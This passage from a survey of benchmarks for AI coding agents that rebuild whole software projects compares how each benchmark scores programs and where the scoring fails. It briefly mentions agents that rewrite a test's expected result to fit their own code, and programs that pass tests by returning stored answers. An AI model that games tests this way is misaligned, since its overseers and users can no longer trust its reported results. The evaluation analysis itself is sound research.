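In a more extreme case from the first version, GPT-4 alone averaged 25% of the features with an interval of ±79.6, which is possible only if it had four runs, three with no features and one with all 17. Yet none of its programs passed any hand-written test. If both columns cover the same runs, GPT-4 as judge found every feature in a program that failed every test. Someone would have to run the program by hand to find out whether the judge or the porting caused the mismatch.

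Porting can also let a faulty program pass. A model that reads the program before rewriting a test may change the expected result to match what the program does, as agents sometimes do when they write their own tests.

### Fixing the interface in advance

In *NL2Repo-Bench*, Ding, Long and colleagues (2025) avoided porting tests by telling the agent which names to use. They chose 104 open-source Python libraries that passed all of their own tests. For each library, a program listed every class and function, and annotators described each one's name, inputs and behaviour in a document averaging about 18,800 tokens. The agent gets this document and an empty workspace. When it stops, the original library's tests run on its code, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

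In December 2025, the best result was 40.2%, from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only three of the 104 libraries passed every test. When the agent could also see the tests, the average rose to 59.4% and 18 libraries passed every test. GPT-6 Astra's results on Zero2Repo show that these scores are out of date.

Publishing the interface reduced mismatches but didn't eliminate them. Many failures came from imports, for example because the agent left out a file that Python needs to recognise a folder as a package. A single failed import can cause every test that depends on it to fail. In other cases, a function's inputs or a class's attributes differed from those the tests used.

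A low score can also have little to do with programming ability. GPT-5 scored 21.7%, and in 84.5% of tasks it never declared the work finished. It often set up part of the library and then waited for a user's confirmation, which no one in the experiment could give. This is a failure for someone who wants the agent to work unattended, but the score is misleadingly low for someone who works alongside it.

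The document also gives the expected folder structure, so the agent has even fewer design decisions to make than it would with only a published interface.

### An existing program as the answer key

A reference implementation can supply the expected results, so that nobody has to work them out from a specification. For RepoZero, the benchmark behind the ACE repair loop, Zhang and colleagues produced the tests as follows:

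1. They chose open-source projects that always give the same output for the same input.
2. A model wrote short programs that each call between 1 and 20 of a project's functions, along with 60 test inputs for each program.
3. They ran each input through the original project 20 times, and dropped it if it caused an error or if the output varied. They kept a program only if at least ten inputs remained.
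4. The agent received a description of the functions and four example inputs with their outputs, and rebuilt the software in another language.

The agent's version has to print exactly the same text as the original. Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Mini-SWE-Agent did best of the systems tested, solving 54.7% of 400 Python-to-JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of 200 C/C++-to-Rust tasks. About 40% of the agents' programs that ran gave the wrong output.

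The comparison here also depends on whether test cases or complete tasks are counted. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same on individual C-to-Rust test cases, at 67.3% and 68.0%. But Claude solved more complete tasks in both agent systems, by 9 points in one and 21 in the other, apparently because GLM-5's failures were spread over more tasks.

Exact text comparison doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, but it can fail a program over formatting. JavaScript normally prints 1 where Python prints 1.0, and that difference would fail a task even if all the arithmetic were right. The four examples help by showing the agent the required format.

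*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished program instead of a list of functions. The agent can run the program and read its documentation, but can't see its code. Other agents create the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it does. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), a study that uses *ProgramBench*, the benchmark has 200 programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, with a median of 770 tests per program.

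In May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully reproduced any of the programs. The best model passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. A perfect score is hard to reach with this many tests. A program with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass them all about 46% of the time.

Even so, the tests run an average of 79.7% of the lines in the original programs. An agent could leave out whatever the other fifth of the code does, and these tests might not reveal it.

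### Fitting old tests to new code

Luo and colleagues did not specify an interface in RepoCraft, so they had to adapt each test to the finished program, as in the L2MAC experiment. A model finds the function most likely to match a task and votes on whether it performs the task. The model then adapts the original project's test to call that function and runs it.

They also ran this whole procedure on the original human-written projects, a check that the L2MAC study lacked.

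| Program | Tasks confirmed by vote, % | Adapted tests passed, % | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written originals | 92.0 | 81.0 | 0.88 |
| ZeroRepo with o3-mini | 75.0 | 69.7 | 0.93 |
| Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.5 | 33.9 | 0.65 |

The originals should pass nearly every test because the tests came from them. They passed 81.0%, so the procedure wrongly failed almost one correct implementation in five. The model sometimes looked in the wrong place, rejected the right function, or adapted the test badly. Without this check, a reader would probably blame the generated program for all of its failures.

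The last column suggests another error. Relative to the votes, ZeroRepo's programs passed more of the adapted tests than the originals did, although the originals should do at least as well on tests written for them. Working tests may be easier to write for simpler code, or the model may have weakened some tests to fit ZeroRepo's code.

A comparison with human evaluators gives some evidence that the scoring was generous. ZeroRepo passed 69.8% of the tests when o3-mini was the evaluator and 62.0% when people were. For Claude Code, the figures were 36.2% and 33.0%. o3-mini may have been more lenient towards ZeroRepo's code because it had also written it. ZeroRepo still leads by 29 points on the human figures, so the ranking does not change.

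### One entry point for any design

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the interface to a single script that takes test inputs as structured text, passes them to the program and returns the results. The agent writes this script, so it can organise the program as it likes and even choose a different programming language.

The benchmark has 480 tasks from open-source projects in 12 languages. Each starts with a deliberately vague request that averages 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the full specification. The agent can ask up to 16 questions of a simulated user, a model that may answer only from prepared notes. Some test cases are public, meaning the agent can get them by asking. The hidden cases include the remaining cases derived from the original projects' tests, plus new edge cases that the researchers checked against the original programs.

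| Model | Public cases passed, % | All cases from the original tests, % | Added edge cases, % | Overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.5 | 41.4 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 32.8 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.0 | 30.7 | 23.5 | 27.0 |

These are the three best of the six models in the July 2026 study. All of them did worse on the added edge cases than on the public ones, and GPT-5.5 would rank first if only the public and original cases counted. No model passed every case on more than 13 of the 480 tasks.

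Agents sometimes fail to provide even the single script that the tests need to reach the program. MiniMax-M2.5 failed to provide it in 189 tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 29. A zero on these tasks doesn't show which features are missing.

In an experiment on 50 of the smaller tasks, GLM-5.1's overall score rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when the public test cases were in the workspace as files it could run. Without the files, it could have obtained the same cases by asking. With them, it recovered slightly fewer of the other hidden requirements. The files probably helped because the agent could check its program immediately and see the exact format the tests used. A low score without the files can therefore reflect trouble setting up tests as well as trouble with the features.

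Scores also depend on the tool the model runs in. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 53.3% in Claude Code but 31.5% in OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped less, from 48.2% to 42.7%, and so outscored GPT-5.5 in OpenHands.

Peng and colleagues added a quality review because a program can pass tests by returning stored answers or despite a badly organised design. A model compares the generated code with the original and scores its behaviour, interface and design. The review scores don't follow the test scores. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest for similar behaviour but came fifth on the tests.

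To check the review, three graduate students scored 200 of the programs. The model's scores correlated only 0.37 to 0.47 with the students' averages and were off by 12 to 18 points out of 100. But the students' agreement with one another was only 0.22 to 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical scores, so some of the apparent error comes from the students' scoring. Because their scores are such an unstable standard, the review is better for finding programs that need a closer look than for ranking agents.

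### Ten utilities rebuilt from their manuals

Command-line programs avoid much of the interface problem because their manuals already list the commands and options. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten Linux utilities, ranging from `cat`, which prints files, to `make`, which builds software from source code.

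The agents couldn't read or run the original programs. They turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, adding public tests where they existed. They then wrote the program and fixed it until it passed the tests. Other agents audited the result, and a person settled ambiguities in the manual.

The new version of `less`, a program for reading text files on screen, passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. But it accepted eleven options that did nothing, because the code read and stored each setting but never used it. Some of the agents' tests checked only that the program accepted an option, and four rounds of audit also missed the fault. Someone who tried the options would have seen that nothing changed on the screen.

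The agent's version of `make` passed all of the agent's own tests and went through more than 20 audits. But when Shafique and colleagues tried to build real software with it, including the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, they found that it could build little beyond a simple C program. Adding the missing features took about another week. Building real software has an advantage over the tests from the manual because its developers relied on features of `make` without knowing which ones this agent would overlook.

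The researchers then tested the finished programs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input. A program fails if it crashes or hangs, so the test needs no expected output. One method used about 12 gigabytes of random data. The other used AFL++, which favours inputs that reach new parts of the code. AFL++ couldn't run on `less`, so that program had only the random-data test. The agents had not used fuzzing during development.

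Fuzzing exposed 19 distinct failures in the human-written utilities and 5 in the agents' versions. The agents' version had fewer failures for five utilities and the same number for the other five. Three of the five failures in the agents' versions came from outside libraries that both versions used. In a fourth, the calculator `dc` tried to compute an enormous number, as the original did. Only the fifth came from the agents' own design. Their indexing program `ptx` used an inefficient method that took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file with no line breaks.

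This is good evidence that agents can write robust programs under careful supervision, but it doesn't show that the programs are correct. A version of `less` with eleven useless options doesn't crash, and leaving out a feature can prevent crashes. The human-written file transfer program `tnftp` crashed on some unusual characters. The agents' version avoided that crash because it silently discards all characters outside basic English text. The human-written command shell `dash` crashed on a strange nested command that the agents' version rejects.

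The agents' programs had also been through repeated security audits and repairs before fuzzing began. The fuzzed versions were therefore the product of a long, supervised process, and an agent's first finished version might do much worse.

### Too few tests, and unstated demands

A faulty program can pass independent tests if there are too few of them. Liu, Xia and colleagues showed this for HumanEval in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), using their EvalPlus system to expand the benchmark's tests about 80-fold. Models' pass rates fell by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts each model had, and some models changed rank. A few inputs cover much of the possible behaviour of a single function like those in HumanEval, but a whole application has far more combinations that tests can miss.

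Tests can also be too demanding. The original project's tests may check behaviour that its documentation never mentions, and Shafique and colleagues found several such cases. They also found that manuals contradicted themselves and that some original programs didn't do what their manuals describe. If the original program counts as correct, an agent that follows the manual will fail in these places. In FeatureArc, some names that the hidden tests needed were also missing from every specification.

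Benchmark designers can look for such demands before they publish. For NL2Repo-Bench, a senior engineer reviewed the failures from trial runs and corrected the documents that had caused some of them. Peng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 build each project from the full specification, then examined its failures and repaired faulty tests or missing requirements. This probably removed many unfair cases. It may also have slightly favoured Claude Opus 4.8, since the researchers fixed the problems it ran into. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in the final results is only one point.

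### Code the model may remember

Another weakness of benchmarks that use well-known open-source projects is that the model may have seen the code in training. An agent that reproduces a library from memory will pass the library's tests, but this doesn't show that the agent could build something new from a specification.

Even with the made-up names in RepoCraft, a model could probably recognise a machine learning library like scikit-learn. Luo and colleagues also let Claude Code and similar agents search the web. Zhang and colleagues went further by requiring a different programming language and banning outside packages, so an agent can't paste in the original code. The agent could still have memorised the algorithm or an existing translation of the code.

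A result from ICAE-Bench suggests that exact recall isn't the main source of its scores. When GLM-5.1 rebuilt the non-Python projects in Python, its overall score rose from 26.6% to 29.9%. If it had depended on remembered code, changing the language should usually have lowered the score. But models tend to be good at Python, which could hide such a loss, and the results varied by original language. C++ projects gained 17 points, while PHP projects lost 15.

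Shafique and colleagues compared the agents' utilities with the originals and noticed no similarities in the code. They acknowledge that the model may still have known these programs from training, as almost any capable model would. Using recent or private projects reduces this risk, but only until those projects also become training data.

### Passing tests and being ready to merge

Functional tests can't show whether a developer would want to keep the code. The slow `ptx` program gives correct results on ordinary files, and a small test wouldn't reveal how slow it is. Poor structure, missing documentation and a lack of tests for later changes may not affect the output either.

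In *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), the evaluation group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of cases, but none of it could be merged into the project without further work. The common problems were too few tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and poor code quality. The exact rate is uncertain because the study covered only 18 tasks and one model, which is now old.

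METR's follow-up in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate accounts for inconsistent reviewing by using the maintainers' judgments of human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. Some objections were about style and quality, but others were that a fix didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught.

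The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a fix after a reviewer comments on it. Many of the rejected fixes might have needed only small changes. The rejection rate therefore measures how much work remains after the tests pass, and it doesn't show that the agents couldn't do that work.
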